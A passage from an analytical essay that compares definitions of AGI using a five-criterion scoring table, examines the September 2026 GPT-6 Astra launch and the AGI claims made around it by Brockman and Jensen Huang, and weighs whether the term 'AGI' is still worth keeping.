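A verdict also depends on whether the definition behind it is suitable for settling a dispute. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published in June 2026, gives definitions of AGI a mark of low, partial or high on five criteria:

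- **Testability:** competent people could turn the definition into a test and agree on the result.
- **Breadth:** the definition requires ability in many areas, and nobody can adjust the areas after seeing a system's results.
- **Autonomy:** the definition states whether a system has to set its own goals or may simply respond to prompts.
- **Comparison:** the definition specifies the person or standard that a system has to match.
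- **Stability:** results from different years remain comparable.

A separate, unscored audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that verdict, who can check or challenge it, and who may change the rules.

| Definition | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at many tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
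| OpenAI's Charter, based on economically valuable work | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Ten domains based on CHC theory | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Chollet's efficient learning | high | high | partial | high | partial |

The CHC-based definition ties with Chollet's for the most high marks. It gets only a partial mark for stability because it leaves some choices, including the domain weights, to its builders. Those weights can't affect the verdict if the required score is 100%, but they can if it is Khoja's 95%.

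The high mark for testability seems generous, since Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may give different scores. One person assigned all the marks and acknowledges that independent raters still need to try the method. The audit doesn't add up the marks, because a total would hide the disagreements the audit is meant to expose.

The audit's trial case is the claim that the AI systems of 2023–2025 were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks. Only the first definition in the table could support that claim, and only if people accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. The CHC-based definition also uses a well-educated adult as its benchmark, but it requires a system to match that adult in every domain. People who make the claim therefore benefit from the prestige of this more demanding standard without applying it.

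All these marks are for one purpose, settling public disputes about whether AGI has arrived. Forecasters might care more about whether a measure follows a steady trend. A regulator who wanted early precautions might accept false alarms and act at a score of 80%, while the parties to a contract might wait for 100%.

### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* quotes his reasons, which were that models were solving mathematics problems that had been open for 100 years and that people could use them in their personal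 lives and to speed up the economy.

Those abilities are impressive, but they don't match a particular definition of AGI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI's Charter instead requires "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A model could meet the first standard without meeting the second. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the launch materials contained no formal claim of AGI.

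A reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was making such a declaration. He replied that the term AGI no longer had contractual consequences, as it once had in the company's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term.

The published evidence consisted of separate benchmark results. OpenAI highlighted 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests skill at exploiting software flaws. Live Science also lists two lower results from OpenAI's data: 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests system administration and software engineering, and 41.4% on the workflow test AutomationBench. The three highlighted results average 99%, and all five average 79%. OpenAI didn't publish either average, and neither would mean much, but the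 difference shows how much a total score could have depended on the choice of tests.

Evidence about paid work would have been most relevant to the Charter's definition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch. Live Science reports that on GDPval-AA v2, a set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, Astra ranked significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol had.

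Jensen Huang then declared AGI on X that Sunday. He cited the progress of OpenAI's models over four years and the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems used to train Astra, according to Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*. The number of chips shows how much computing OpenAI bought, but is little evidence of what the model can do. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus asked whether Huang, whose company sells the chips, had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

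It was also Huang's second such announcement of the year. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes how he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI had already been achieved, pointing to the success of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. TechSpot adds that on an earnings call he had also dismissed the milestone as senseless.

Neither man cited a composite AGI score among his reasons. The only aggregate score in the debate was Artificial Analysis's general index, which critics used against the claim. Astra only matched GPT-5.6 Sol on it and trailed models from Anthropic and Meta. But the index has no threshold for AGI, so Astra's score of 61 can't refute the announcement, and a higher score couldn't have confirmed it.

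Marcus could have used a composite score, since he co-wrote the ten-domain definition with 32 others. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Marcus complained that Huang gave "no evidence and no definitions", then offered a different list of ten requirements, of which he thought Astra met one or two. Forrester objects that several of these requirements describe something closer to superintelligence and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts.

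Nobody had published a ten-domain grading of Astra for either side to cite. One would have given people specific tests to argue about, such as whether Astra could remember a story two days later, but it wouldn't have shown which definition to prefer.

ARC Prize, whose benchmark produced the most striking result, was more careful than either executive. It wrote that Astra had made meaningful progress, but "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and goals, while the real world is more open-ended.

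### Whether to drop the term

Days before Astra's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best and said he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term. Some researchers reject the search for a shared definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* summarises their view that people disagree about AGI because they disagree about which abilities matter and what kind of future to build, which more test results can't resolve.

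The best argument for dropping the term is that important decisions don't need it. OpenAI classified Astra as having reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Axios reports that the company therefore restricted access to the model's strongest hacking abilities. That precaution would have made equal sense whether or not Astra was AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves define separate terms for an AI that can create a pandemic pathogen and for one that can carry out AI research without people, and note that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. A law firm can test how well software writes the memos it needs without asking whether the software is generally intelligent.

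Defenders of the term can reply that investors, politicians and companies will keep using it whatever researchers do. If researchers stop defining it, people with products to sell will define it alone. A shared definition also makes forecasts comparable. AI Frontiers contrasts the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that AGI was about a decade away with predictions from Anthropic's leaders of extremely capable AI by 2026 or 2027. Without a shared definition, nobody can tell how much of that difference comes from disagreement about the speed of progress and how much from different meanings of the word. Separate tests for hacking and biology also don't answer the question about breadth that the term was invented to address.

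This reply is a better defence of published definitions than of the term "AGI" alone. If a company announced that its model had scored 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains without external tools, other people could check the claim without first agreeing that the model deserved to be called AGI.
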